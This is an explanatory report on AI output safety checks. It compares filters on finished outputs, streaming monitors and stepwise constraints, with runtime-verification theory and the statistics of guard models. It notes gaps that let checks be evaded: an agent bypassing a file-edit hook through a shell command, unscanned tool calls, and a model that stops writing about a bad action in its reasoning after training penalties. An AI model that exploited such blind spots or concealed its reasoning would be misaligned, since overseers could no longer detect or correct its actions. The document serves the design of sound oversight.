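# Constraining a model's intermediate steps versus checking only its final output for safety

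## How models and agents produce an output, and where a check can sit

A generative model is a program that produces text, images or actions in response to a request, and most current ones work in steps. A language model adds a short piece of text at a time. An image generator removes noise from a picture little by little. An AI agent, which is a language model with access to software tools, takes one action after another. Developers who want to keep harmful material out of the result can therefore check only the finished output, or they can watch or restrict the steps that lead to it.

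Suppose a customer asks a shop's AI assistant for a letter confirming an order. The customer record in the model's input includes a full payment card number, which the shop forbids in any letter. The shop could search the finished letter for the number and withhold the letter if the number is there. It could instead search the text while the model is writing and halt the run once the first twelve of the sixteen digits have appeared in order. Or, whenever the text so far ends in those twelve digits, software could remove the thirteenth from the options for what comes next, so that the model has to continue some other way. All three methods keep the complete number out of the letter. But the customer gets no letter with the first method, half a letter with the second, and a whole letter with the third, with something odd where the number would have been.

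### Text, one token at a time

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with an integer index in a fixed vocabulary. Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), an OpenAI engineer's account of the company's coding agent Codex, describes how software translates the prompt into tokens, the model produces new tokens, and software translates those back into text. For every new token, the model first computes a score, called a logit, for each entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and a sampler picks one token according to them, as Together AI's *Structured outputs* explains. The chosen token joins the text and the computation starts again, so the model draws each token xᵢ₊₁ from the distribution p(xᵢ₊₁ | x₁, …, xᵢ), where the bar means "given". The run ends when the model samples an end marker or reaches a length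 limit.

In ordinary sampling, a token is final once the sampler has picked it, and every later token depends on it. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) therefore treats writing as a sequence of decisions. The state is the text so far, the action is the choice of the next token, and the new state is the text with that token added. This lets the paper use ideas from constrained reinforcement learning, which studies how to maximise a reward while keeping certain costs within set limits.

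### Images, from noise to picture

Most readers will have seen the output of a diffusion model. Its developers take real pictures, add random noise to them in stages, and train the model to reverse the process. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and works backwards. Flow models are close relatives. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization*, to shorten the title of *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026), sets out their sampling rule in one line:

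xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + (tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ) · v(xᵢ, tᵢ, c)

Here xᵢ is the current image, c is the user's prompt encoded as numbers, and t is time, which runs from 1 (all noise) to 0 (finished image). The function v is a neural network that gives a direction of change for the whole image. It points towards the average of all the clean images consistent with the current noisy one. Each step moves the image a little in that direction, making it slightly less noisy. Coarse structure appears first and fine detail later, according to *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025).

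A reader can judge half a letter as the first half of the whole, but a half-denoised picture already covers the full canvas, under noise, and the next step changes all of it. A check partway through denoising has to use either the noisy image or the average that v points to, and early in the run that average blends many possible pictures.

### Agents, alternating between model and tools

In an agent, a surrounding program (often called the harness) builds a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness runs any tool call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call. Anthropic's *Agent loop* describes the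 same cycle for Claude models. Bolin points out that a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

He also notes that the closing message is often not the main product. A coding agent's main output is usually the code it has written or edited on the user's machine, and the message may only report that a file now exists. A check of the message alone would miss most of what the agent did.

Each tool call is also text that the model samples token by token. So an agent run has steps at two scales, tokens within a call and calls within the run, and a check can work at either.

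### Three kinds of check

A *trace* is the recorded sequence of steps in one run: the tokens of a reply, the successive states of an image, or an agent's actions and their results. A *prefix* is the part of a trace produced so far. An agent's trace can be longer than the model's input. Codex, for example, replaces the history with a shorter version when a conversation exceeds the amount of text the model can take in, so a check that depends on early steps needs its own record of them.

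An *endpoint filter* checks only the finished output, then releases or withholds it. A *streaming monitor* checks each prefix as it appears and can stop the run, but does not choose the next step. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) calls these approaches "full detection" and "partial detection". *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) places them on one scale by when the check runs. For a reply of T tokens, the most frequent monitor runs at steps 1, 2, …, T, and a check on the whole response runs once, at step T. The per-token monitor can react soonest, but it needs one call to the checking model per token and often has to judge an incomplete thought. The check at step T has all the context but runs only after generation is over. SentGuard itself runs at the end of each sentence.

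Many monitors check the prefix generated so far for the earliest point at which it became unsafe. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) instead proposes that the monitor estimate how harmful the likely continuations are. Such a monitor can stop a run earlier, while the text is still harmless, but this makes its decisions easier to dispute.

A *path constraint* is a rule applied during generation that limits or changes which next steps are possible. Its most common use has little to do with safety: it ensures that a model's output is in JSON, a strict data format that other programs often need. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains how this works. After every token, software determines which tokens could legally come next and sets the probability of all others to zero. For instance, an opening brace is legal at the very start, but not once the model has begun to write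 a field name. The technique is now routine, and Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes it as available across the company's current models, for tool inputs as well as replies. The guarantee covers only what the rule specifies, and OpenAI warns that a valid JSON object can still contain wrong values.

Path constraints can act on a model's internal activations instead of the list of tokens. Chen and colleagues learn a region of the activations that corresponds to safe text. When the activations fall outside that region, their method moves them to a nearby point inside it before the model produces the next token. In an image generator, a constraint would alter the denoising step, and in an agent, it would restrict the tool calls.

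Written instructions are not path constraints, although people often use them as if they were. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent prompted never to send emails without approval. The instruction makes unapproved emails less likely, but if the model proposes one anyway, the prompt cannot stop it.

### Observing, stopping and altering

"Monitoring" can mean recording, flagging or blocking what a system does, and a monitor can have one of these abilities without the others. The safety controls on Microsoft's AI platform have one setting that annotates a risky output and another that also blocks it, according to the company's *Guardrails overview*. FORGE, the agent monitor in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), has two separate channels. One records messages, tool calls and results, and which of these may depend on others. The other holds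 each proposed action until a policy engine returns a verdict.

Anthropic's documentation describes hooks, which are functions that a developer attaches to events in an agent run. What a hook can do depends on when it runs. A hook that runs before a tool call can allow, refuse or rewrite the call. One example redirects a file to a sandbox, a folder set apart from the real ones. A hook that runs after the call can change what the model reads about the result, but the tool has already run. A developer can also run a hook in the background so that the agent does not wait for it. Such a hook is useful for logging but cannot block anything.

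A monitor can block an action without ending the run. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026), the monitor suspends a proposed tool call, works out what state the call would leave the system in, and checks that state against the policy. If the policy forbids it, the monitor blocks the call and returns an explanation, and the agent tries something else. This is a path constraint in the sense above because the run continues with fewer options; if the same verdict ended the run, the check would be a streaming monitor. The policies can also depend on what the agent did earlier, which is important for agents that handle private data.

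A check can use these powers only on what passes through the point where it sits. Anthropic gives the example of a hook that stops an agent from editing a settings file with its file-editing tools but doesn't run if the agent writes to the same file through a shell command. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a check's position determines which operations it can inspect and which effects it can block. Microsoft offers four positions for agents: the user's input, the proposed tool call, the tool's response and the final output. A developer who checks for violent content only at the first and last positions leaves everything in between unscanned.

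Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, but access to it varies in a similar way. In the Codex exchange that Bolin prints, the reasoning comes back as a short readable summary plus an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can decrypt. A check on the user's machine would therefore have access to less of the reasoning than one that OpenAI runs.

The check itself can also fail. If one of Anthropic's hooks crashes before a tool call, the call still proceeds to the ordinary permission rules by default, though the developer can choose to block it instead. A hook that times out at the same point blocks the call.

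### The release point

The *release point* is the moment when an output reaches a user or changes something in the world. A check must finish before then to prevent harm, because a later check can only limit or report the harm.

Images are normally released once, at the end of generation. Nobody sees the noisy intermediate states, so waiting to filter the finished picture exposes nobody to unsafe content in the meantime and wastes only the computing time spent on pictures that the filter discards. Previews are an exception. *DiffusionBrowser* (2025) presents a method for showing users interactive previews of a diffusion run, and users of such a tool see the unfinished picture before a final filter can check it.

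Text is different because people read it as it arrives. A long reply takes a while to generate, so most chat services display tokens as the model produces them. *Sanitize Your Responses* (2025) points out that users therefore see parts of a reply before they have been checked. Providers can choose whether to allow this. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two settings for Amazon's model-hosting service. By default, the service holds back each chunk of text until it has been scanned, which adds some delay. In the other setting, it sends chunks at once, scans them in the background, and blocks later chunks if it finds something. Under that setting, the customer in the opening example might well have read most of the card number before the letter broke off. Yu and colleagues reduce the delay with a buffer. The model writes the next sentence while the monitor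 checks the previous one, so the reader stays about a sentence behind.

An agent has many release points. An email is sent when the tool call runs, and a deleted file may be unrecoverable, so a filter on the agent's final message runs too late to prevent either. Some calls matter less than others. Listing the files in a folder changes nothing, and redirecting a write to a sandbox in effect postpones its release, because the developer can still discard the file.

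"Final output" is therefore ambiguous for agents. A check that judges a complete tool call before it executes is an endpoint filter for that call, but it also checks an intermediate step of the run. Some of the apparent disagreement between advocates of the two approaches comes from defining the output differently.

### Where the positions part

Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether a harm first occurs at an identifiable point in the output. Writing out the card number breaks the rule at the sixteenth digit, and nothing written afterwards can undo that. A letter that misleads the customer by leaving out a fee may have no such point before its last line, because the next sentence could always mention the fee. Computer scientists make this distinction precise with *safety properties* ("something bad never happens") and *liveness properties* ("something good eventually happens").

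Even when a run goes wrong at a specific point, a monitor is useful only if warning signs appear early enough to act on and appear less often in harmless runs. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a chat reply and an agent that makes a long series of individually ordinary tool calls.

Path constraints can also make the rest of the output worse. When software forbids a token, its probability passes to the other tokens, and the model may continue with text it would rarely have written otherwise. The resulting letter obeys the rule, but it may be worse than the letters the model would have written if it had left out the card without being forced to.

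The last dispute is over whether to penalise a model during training when a check finds something bad in its reasoning. The model may then stop planning the bad action, or it may still take the action but stop writing about it. Its reasoning could look the same in either case.

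## What a monitor can conclude from an unfinished run

A streaming monitor sees only a prefix of a run, and a definite verdict has to hold for every way the run could continue. For some requirements, an early prefix can justify such a verdict, but for others no prefix can, even if the monitor makes no mistakes and has unlimited computing time. Runtime verification, the branch of computer science that checks running programs against formal specifications, has a theory for telling these requirements apart. The theory was developed for programs that may run indefinitely, such as operating systems and servers, but it assumes only a sequence of steps, so it also applies to tokens and tool calls.

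### Safety and liveness

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, introduced the terms "safety" and "liveness" for programs in which several processes run at once. The processes can interleave their steps in too many ways to test exhaustively, so Lamport looked for proofs instead. He found that correctness involves two types of statement. A safety property states that "something will not happen", and a liveness property states that "something must happen". In his main example, one process puts messages into a buffer and another takes them out. One safety property of this program is that the first process never adds a message to a full buffer. An example of a liveness property is that a program terminates if its input is correct.

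The formal term "safety" has nothing to do with harm, and Lamport's wording contains neither "bad" nor "good". "The reply never contains the letter e" is a safety property, but "The assistant eventually warns the patient" is not, even when a lot depends on the warning.

Exact definitions of both terms appear in Alpern and Schneider (1985), *Defining Liveness*. A run is an infinite sequence of states, and if a program stops, its last state repeats forever. A property is a set of runs, namely all those that meet the requirement. Let P be a property, σ a run and σᵢ its first i states, and write αβ for a prefix α followed by a continuation β. Then:

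- P is a *safety property* if every run σ outside P has some prefix σᵢ such that σᵢβ is outside P for every β.
- P is a *liveness property* if every finite prefix α has some continuation β such that αβ is in P.

The σᵢ in the first definition is a *bad prefix*, meaning that a run that starts with it violates the requirement no matter what follows. Every violation of a safety property therefore contains a bad prefix, while a liveness property has none. Alpern and Schneider point out that the bad thing in a safety property must happen at an identifiable point, but the good thing in a liveness property need not. For example, if a process has to keep making progress forever, no single step is the good thing.

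Many requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties. One example is "delete nothing without approval, and eventually send the report". An agent that idles forever violates this requirement, but no prefix of its run is bad, because the agent could still send the report. The requirement is therefore not a safety property. It is not a liveness property either, because an agent that deletes an unapproved file has produced a bad prefix. The requirement combines one property of each kind, and Alpern and Schneider prove that every property P can be written as S ∩ L, where S is a safety property and L is a liveness property.

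To prove this, let S contain every run that has no bad prefix for P, and let L contain every run except those that are in S but not in P. The runs in both S and L are then exactly the runs in P. L is a liveness property if every prefix α has a continuation in L. If α has a continuation in P, that run is also in L. Otherwise, α is a bad prefix, so every run that begins with α is outside S and therefore in L.

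The theorem's S can be useless to a monitor. If P is a liveness property, S is the set of all runs, so no run can violate it. Alpern and Schneider also prove that if the program has at least two states, every property is the intersection of two liveness properties. Splitting a requirement in two is therefore no evidence that a monitor can check either half.

### True, false and inconclusive

A monitor can confirm that some requirements are met before a run ends. If a requirement is a *guarantee property*, or co-safety property, every run that satisfies it contains a *good prefix*, which ensures that the run satisfies the requirement whatever follows. The negation of a safety property is always a guarantee property. For example, a monitor would confirm "the agent deletes an unapproved file at some point" at the same step where it would report a violation of "the agent never deletes an unapproved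 file".

The monitors in Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart's *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* return one of three verdicts: "false" after a bad prefix, "true" after a good one and "inconclusive" after any other. One of the paper's examples is a program that must finish initialising before it starts any threads (parallel strands of execution). The verdict starts as "inconclusive". It changes permanently to "false" if a thread starts first, or to "true" if initialisation finishes first. With only two verdicts, a user could not tell a program that had initialised safely from one that could still start a thread too early.

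To get such a monitor, the user writes the requirement in linear temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Software turns the formula into two automata, simple machines that move between a fixed set of states as they read the run. One tracks whether the run so far can still continue in a way that satisfies the formula, and the other whether it can still continue in a way that violates it. The verdict is "false" if no satisfying continuation remains and "true" if no violating one remains. In the worst case, the number of states grows doubly exponentially with the formula's length, but Bauer and colleagues found that it was in the same range as the formula's length on 54 specifications from practice.

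A monitor of this kind gives its verdict as early as possible. Every extension of a bad prefix is also bad, so a run that has any bad prefix has a shortest one, and the monitor outputs "false" there. Some other algorithms respond later because they work through the formula piece by piece and wait until the prefix contains a full explanation of the violation. Bauer and colleagues give three formulas that all mean "p always holds", but one of them has a redundant clause that prevents any finite prefix from fully explaining a violation. A slower monitor would never report a violation of that formula, although the violation is certain as soon as p fails.

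### Three rules for an agent

Suppose a company gives its agent the rule "never delete a file without approval for that file". This is a safety property. A trace in which the agent lists a folder, asks about file A, receives approval and deletes A follows the rule so far. If the agent then deletes file B without asking, the trace becomes a bad prefix at that step, and no later approval can undo the violation. This rule has no good prefixes, because the agent could always delete an unapproved file next. The monitor can therefore output "false" or "inconclusive" but never "true". A rule under which one approval covers all later deletions does have good prefixes. Once the approval arrives, the monitor can output "true" and switch off.

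The deletion is the first step at which a monitor can reach a verdict on file B, so the monitor can save the file only by judging the proposed tool call before it runs.

A monitor can confirm that an agent has met the requirement "eventually send a report", but it can never conclude that the agent has violated it. The prefix that ends with the sending of the report is good, and no earlier prefix is bad, because the agent could still send it. Until then, the monitor returns "inconclusive", whether the agent started a minute ago or has been idle for a week. Bauer (2010), in *Monitorability of ω-regular languages*, notes that a requirement of this form is both a guarantee property and a liveness property, so monitors can handle some liveness properties.

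A monitor can never conclude from an unfinished run that the property "every request is eventually answered" holds or fails. After any finite prefix α, including the empty one, the run could continue with an answer and then no further requests, which would satisfy the property, so α is not a bad prefix. The run could also continue with a new request that is never answered, which would violate the property, so α is not a good prefix either. Waiting longer doesn't help, because a request that has gone unanswered for a thousand steps may still be answered at the next one.

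Replacing "eventually" with a deadline lets a monitor detect violations in an unfinished run. "Every request gets an answer within ten steps" is a safety property, and its shortest bad prefixes end when the tenth step after some request passes without an answer. People who write "eventually" in a specification often have such a limit in mind.

### Monitorability

In 2006, Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks proposed a test for whether a run is worth monitoring further. In Bauer's formulation, a property is *monitorable* if every finite prefix u has a finite continuation v such that uv is a good or a bad prefix. In other words, a definite verdict is still possible whatever the monitor has observed so far. Bauer and colleagues call a prefix "ugly" if no verdict is possible after it, so a property is monitorable exactly when it has no ugly prefixes.

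Every safety property and every guarantee property passes this test. The rule about requests fails it because even the empty prefix is ugly. Such rules are common in practice. Bauer and colleagues ran their monitor generator on 97 formulas from a collection of specifications of real systems, and for 43 of them the resulting monitor had only one state, "inconclusive". Bauer proves that deciding whether a formula has this problem is PSPACE-complete, which under the usual assumptions of complexity theory rules out a fast general test.

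Classifying a property only as monitorable or not doesn't show which verdicts a monitor can reach, or when. In *Refining the Safety–Liveness Classification of Temporal Properties According to Monitorability*, Peled and Havelund refine the definition of monitorability and give algorithms that determine which verdicts a monitor can expect, both before and during the run. Their classification also includes guarantee properties, the counterpart of safety, and properties without good prefixes, the counterpart of liveness. If a property has no good prefixes, every prefix could still lead to a violation. The rule about requests has no good prefixes and is also a liveness property, so it has no bad prefixes either.

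It is useful to check during a run which verdicts are still possible, because they can change. Suppose the monitored property is "the agent's first action is to load the company's rules, and after that every request is eventually answered". Before the run, the monitor could still reach the verdict "false", since the agent might do something else first. Once the agent has loaded the rules, the monitor can no longer reach any verdict. Peled and Havelund note that an ugly prefix, meaning one after which no verdict is possible, stays ugly however the run continues, so the monitor might as well stop.

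*An Operational Guide to Monitorability with Applications to Regular Properties*, by Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, ranks properties by what a monitor can guarantee about them. Every verdict must be irrevocable, so that nothing later in the run can change it, and *sound*, meaning never wrong. The more a user demands of the monitor beyond this, the fewer properties qualify. For each level of the resulting hierarchy, the table gives a requirement that reaches that level but not the next. The second and fourth examples are this section's own.

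| Level | What the monitor guarantees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | It never gives a wrong verdict, but may never give one at all | An error occurs only finitely many times |
| Informative | At least one possible run leads to a verdict | The agent loads the rules first, and every later request is eventually answered |
| Persistently informative | A verdict remains possible after every prefix | Failure never occurs, and success eventually does |
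| Partially complete | It catches every violation, or it confirms every success | Never delete a file without approval for that file |
| Complete | It catches every violation and confirms every success | Only requirements that all runs meet or that none does |

"Monitorable", as defined above, corresponds to the third level. Aceto and colleagues show that Pnueli and Zaks's definition also has a weaker reading, which corresponds to the second level. Two tools that both claim to handle "monitorable" properties may therefore offer different guarantees.

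A requirement at the third level can be violated without the monitor ever giving a verdict. "Failure never occurs, and success eventually does" is at this level because a failure could come at any moment, and the monitor would then return "false". But the monitor gives no verdict on a run that idles forever with neither failure nor success, which violates the requirement, or on a run that succeeds and never fails, which satisfies it. By contrast, if a monitor for a safety property never gave a verdict, the property would hold. Bauer and colleagues use a different formula to show that a violation can go without a verdict, and conclude that for monitorable properties in general, even the permanent absence of a verdict doesn't rule out a violation.

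Which level a developer needs depends on the job. In Aceto and colleagues' example, a monitor that checks untrusted input to a critical component must catch every violation, while a best-effort search for bugs can miss some. A check that decides whether to release an AI system's output is more like the monitor on untrusted input. *Monitorability for Runtime Verification* (Havelund and Peled, 2023) reports that most practical work in runtime verification focuses on safety properties because a monitor can always detect their violation in finite time.

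### Runs with a maximum length

The bottom row of the table rests on an assumption that does not hold for most AI systems. Aceto and colleagues allow a run to stop at any step without notifying the monitor. A run could therefore end before its first step, so a complete monitor would have to give a verdict before reading anything. Since verdicts are irrevocable, that verdict would apply to every other run as well. A language model's reply instead ends with a marker that the monitor can read, or at a length limit that the developer has set.

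If a developer caps the length of a run, every requirement on that run has a definite answer by the end, because the monitor has read the whole trace and no continuations are left to consider. "Eventually" now means "before the limit", so the difference between safety and liveness no longer determines what a monitor can find out, and only how early it can do so matters. Let N be the maximum number of tokens. After k tokens, a prefix is bad if no continuation of at most N − k tokens would satisfy the requirement. A capped run has fewer possible continuations than an unlimited one, so the verdict may come sooner and can't come later.

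Suppose a reply of at most 200 tokens must contain a particular 10-token warning, word for word. The warning can start no later than token 191. Up to token 190, a reply that has not yet included the warning could still do so, and the monitor's verdict is "inconclusive". If generation continues and token 191 does not begin the warning, a violation is certain, unless the warning is already under way. If it began at token 188, for example, the verdict stays "inconclusive" until the warning is complete or a token departs from it. The verdict can be "true" as early as token 10, if the reply opens with the warning.

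In a full-length reply that never begins the warning, the monitor can stop the run only nine tokens before an endpoint filter would have found the same fault. No better design could stop the run any earlier, because a satisfactory reply was still possible until then. If the same phrase were banned instead of required, the monitor would detect a violation when the tenth token of the phrase appeared, which could be as early as token 10, but it could not confirm a clean reply before token 191.

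A monitor can reach a verdict earlier if it has information about the system. Bauer and colleagues treat the program as a black box, so their monitors count every sequence of steps as a possible continuation. Suppose an agent may make at most 50 tool calls and, to produce a report, needs one call each to fetch the data, write the file and send it, in that order. If it has not fetched the data by the end of call 48, it cannot finish in time. A monitor that ignored the order of these calls would have to wait until call 50 to reach that verdict.

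Replies often end before the limit, so a developer may also want to know what the verdict would be if the run stopped now. Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier (2011), in *What can you verify and Enforce at Runtime?*, argue for verdicts of this sort. They consider requirements of the form "either p is always true or q is eventually true". For example, a rule might require that a reply either never mentions a medicine or eventually gives a dosage warning. The three-valued verdict is "inconclusive" both after two sentences that mention no medicine and after two that recommend one without the warning, yet only the first reply would comply if it stopped there. Aceto and colleagues found an inconsistency in the definition of monitorability that Falcone and colleagues go on to propose, but this example does not depend on that definition.

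A provisional verdict can change with the next sentence, so a developer should not treat it as a proof. The same is true of a verdict from a monitor that estimates where a run is likely to go, like the one *Predict, Don't React* proposes. At token 150 of the 200-token reply, such a monitor might predict from earlier runs that the warning is not coming. Even if it were right nearly every time, it would still stop some replies that were about to comply, and developers would need to measure how many.

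### Halting a run and holding actions back

Enforcing a property requires changing the run as well as reaching a verdict on it. Falcone and colleagues trace the idea to Fred Schneider's *security automata*, which monitor a program and halt it when it deviates from the required property. An automaton that examines each step before it takes effect can halt the run before the step that would complete a bad prefix. In this report's terms, a security automaton is a streaming monitor with an exact rule.

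Security automata can enforce only safety properties. An automaton lets a run continue as long as each new prefix is acceptable, so the runs it never halts are exactly those without a bad prefix, which is how a safety property is defined. It cannot make an idle agent send a report, and halting the agent before it sends the report ensures that the report is never sent.

Some safety properties have no working monitor. Falcone and colleagues cite a result by Viswanathan and Kim that a monitor must be able to recognise violations by computation. "The agent never starts a program that would run forever" is formally a safety property, and the bad prefix ends when the agent starts such a program. But no algorithm can recognise all and only the programs that would run forever, so software cannot always detect that moment, and a general monitor for this rule cannot exist.

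The *edit automata* of Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker are monitors that can also hold back actions and insert them into the run later. Suppose every payment an agent makes must eventually have an entry in the accounts. This rule has the same form as the one about requests and answers, so no monitor could ever give a verdict on it. But an edit automaton can enforce it by holding back each payment until the agent writes the matching entry, then releasing both in order. If the entry never comes, the payment never goes out, and a run without payments satisfies the rule.

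The properties that edit automata can enforce are called *infinite renewal properties*. An infinite run satisfies such a property exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes would satisfy it as finished runs. In the example, a prefix satisfies the property whenever every payment has its entry, and the automaton releases actions only in batches that extend one such prefix to another. Falcone and colleagues report that this class includes all safety properties and some but not all liveness properties.

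Holding actions back has limits. An automaton that can release only what the agent has already produced cannot send a report that the agent never wrote. The method also fails if the agent needs the result of a held action before it can continue. For example, if the entry in the accounts has to include the bank's confirmation number, the agent cannot write the entry until the automaton releases the payment, which the automaton will not do until it has the entry. This problem is common with tool calls, because the model usually has to read their results. It is much less common with text, because the model can write the next sentence whether or not anyone has received the last one.

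An endpoint filter amounts to an extreme edit automaton that holds back the entire output, then releases all of it or none. If it can judge a requirement correctly on a complete text, it can therefore ensure that every reply it releases meets that requirement, including one like the 10-token warning. Amazon's default setting for streamed replies is between this and immediate release, because it holds back one chunk at a time until a scan is complete.

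### Requirements on more than one run

The requirements so far each apply to a single run, but others apply only to a set of runs. Suppose a bank's assistant must not let an applicant's ethnicity affect its advice on loans. If it advises against a loan, a monitor can't tell from that trace alone whether it broke the rule, since a fair assistant and a biased one could both have produced the trace. To find a violation, someone has to compare it with the trace of an application that differs only in the applicant's ethnicity.

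Falcone and colleagues, following Schneider, use "property" only for requirements on single runs and call the wider class of requirements "policies". Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider later introduced the term *hyperproperty*. An ordinary property is a set of traces, and a system has it if every trace the system can produce is in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, and a system has it if the set of all traces the system can produce is one of those sets. The standard example is *noninterference*, from computer security, which requires that secret inputs make no difference to what an outsider can observe. Checking this means comparing runs with different secrets.

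If a system always responds the same way to the same input, two traces can be enough to prove a violation. A language model samples its tokens at random, so two replies may differ by chance, and a tester needs many runs of each version of the application. "The assistant refuses at most one harmless request in a hundred" is also a requirement on many runs. Waiting for the end of a run does not help with requirements like these, because an endpoint filter that judges each output separately still has only one trace, even though that trace is complete.

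## The case for judging only the finished output

An endpoint filter checks the complete text, so no later text can change the result. This lets it check requirements that a streaming monitor cannot settle partway through, such as whether a letter ever mentions the fee. It also works without access to the model, makes one check instead of hundreds, and does not restrict how the model reaches a good answer. Its protection depends on how often it is wrong and on what the developer does when it flags something.

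### Reasons to wait for the end

A safety check can be less accurate on partial text than on the finished output. If a user asks whether drinking bleach cures infections, a good reply might first present the claim as its believers make it, then explain why bleach is poisonous. Halfway through, that reply reads like dangerous advice. Sentences that are harmless individually can also add up to instructions for a crime.

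An endpoint filter needs the prompt and the reply, but not the model's weights, probabilities or reasoning. A company can therefore put the same filter behind several models, including rented ones it cannot inspect, and can change the filter without retraining any of them. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) presents a safety system for small language models that works this way. Its rules and thresholds are outside the model, so a developer can replace the model and keep the rest of the system.

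Checking only the finished output also lets a developer spend more on each check. A monitor that checks a 500-token reply at every token makes 500 judgements. For the same money, a developer could run one check that costs 500 times as much, perhaps with a larger model that reasons before it answers. Each extra judgement also adds a chance of a false alarm. If every check on a harmless reply had an independent 0.1% chance of raising one, 500 checks would flag 39% of harmless replies. In practice the checks cover overlapping text, so their errors are far from independent and the true figure would be lower, but it can't be lower than the rate for a single check.

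Checking only the final output also lets a model make mistakes and correct them. A model can make an error early in a proof, find it and recover, and a coding agent can break a program's tests and then fix the program. A rule against wrong steps would stop both. Developers who grade agents only on outcomes rely on the same argument. It holds as long as someone can still undo the mistakes, so it does not cover actions such as sending an email.

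### How current filters work

Most text filters are *guard models*, language models trained to classify text. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) describes the usual design, in which the guard model receives the prompt and the reply and predicts one more token, the verdict. According to *GLiGuard* (2026), well-known guard models such as Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard classify text against a predefined list of harms. Some newer guard models are more flexible. *TRACE* (2026) describes YuFeng-XGuard, a family from Alibaba that reasons about a text and accepts user-defined categories.

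According to *Safety Reconstructed*, a guard model that gives its verdict as a single token can be overconfident on jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) and on replies from unfamiliar models. The paper argues that training on one token makes a guard model more likely to rely on a few telltale features instead of learning what safe and unsafe text look like.

OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the gpt-oss-safeguard models, from October 2025, for classifying content against a policy that the developer provides as input. Developers can therefore change a rule by editing that policy. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger model scored 46.3% on OpenAI's internal multi-policy benchmark, against 43.2% for GPT-5. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands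 of labelled examples still did better on complex tasks.

Reasoning about every reply takes a lot of computation, so in areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small classifiers to pick out content that might be relevant and a reasoning model to review it. In some launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of total computing power, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*.

SAFESHIELD's output check combines four tests. The first uses explicit rules to find disallowed content, and the second looks for harmful meaning that the rules miss. The third generates several more replies to the same prompt and treats disagreement among them as a sign that the model is making things up. If the system has retrieved documents to help the model answer, the fourth checks whether they support the reply.

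Zhou and colleagues tested input and output checks on 400 harmful prompts. With neither check, 16.5% produced an unsafe reply. The output check alone reduced this to 6.75%, and the input check alone to 0.25%. Adding the output check to the input check made no further difference, which the researchers attribute to a test set made up mainly of openly harmful requests. On a separate set of 120 cases where the reply itself was the problem, the system was right 70% of the time. Many of these cases called for a value judgement, for example about comparisons between social groups.

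Another of their experiments qualifies the claim that a filter needs only the text. When they withheld the retrieved documents from the output check, its accuracy fell from 96.0% to 69.5%. The check needed the documents the model had read, though not access to the model's internals.

Some image and video filters also check the finished output. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5* describes a monitor for a September 2026 image system that reasons about both text and pictures. The monitor checks everything that goes into the image generator, then checks the final image before the user sees it. The *Sora 2 System Card* describes output blocking that runs after the system has generated the whole video. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* also mentions "step-wise evaluations" that block unsafe images and videos in real time, so OpenAI does not rely only on checking the final output.

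### Drawing again until an output passes

When a filter flags an output, the developer can refuse the request or have the model generate another output. Generating new outputs until one passes the filter is called *rejection sampling*.

For a given prompt, let p(y) be the probability that the model produces the output y. Let A be the set of outputs that pass the filter, and let Z be their total probability:

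Z = Σ p(y), summed over all y in A

The procedure returns a particular passing output y on draw k if the first k − 1 draws all fail and draw k produces y. The probability of this is (1 − Z)ᵏ⁻¹ · p(y). Adding up over all possible values of k gives

p(y) · [1 + (1 − Z) + (1 − Z)² + …] = p(y) / Z

for outputs in A, and zero for all others. This is the model's own distribution, restricted to passing outputs and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. If one acceptable letter was twice as likely as another before filtering, it is still twice as likely afterwards. Stepwise constraints often distort these ratios.

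The method exactly reproduces the model's distribution over the outputs the filter accepts, including any harmful ones the filter misses.

Each draw passes with probability Z, so the expected number of draws is 1/Z. For an ordinary request with Z = 0.99, that is about one. But Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, give an example where Z is tiny. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for test files for a database program and checked the results against a formal grammar. Only 2 of 500 samples passed. If Z is really 0.4%, the model must generate an average of 250 complete files to get a usable one, and about 750 for a 95% chance of at least one. No number of draws guarantees success, so a practical system needs a limit, after which it refuses.

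### When the filter makes mistakes

Suppose 90% of the model's outputs for some request are harmful. The filter misses 5% of harmful outputs and flags 1% of harmless ones. On a single draw, the chance that the output is harmful and passes the filter is 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5%, and the chance that it is harmless and passes is 0.10 × 0.99 = 9.9%. The filter flags the remaining 85.6%.

If the developer refuses whenever the filter flags an output, harmful output reaches the user in 4.5% of such requests. If the developer instead keeps drawing new outputs until one passes, the user always gets an output, and the chance that it is harmful is 4.5 / (4.5 + 9.9), or about 31%. The filter is equally accurate in both cases, but redrawing replaces each refusal with another chance for a harmful output to pass.

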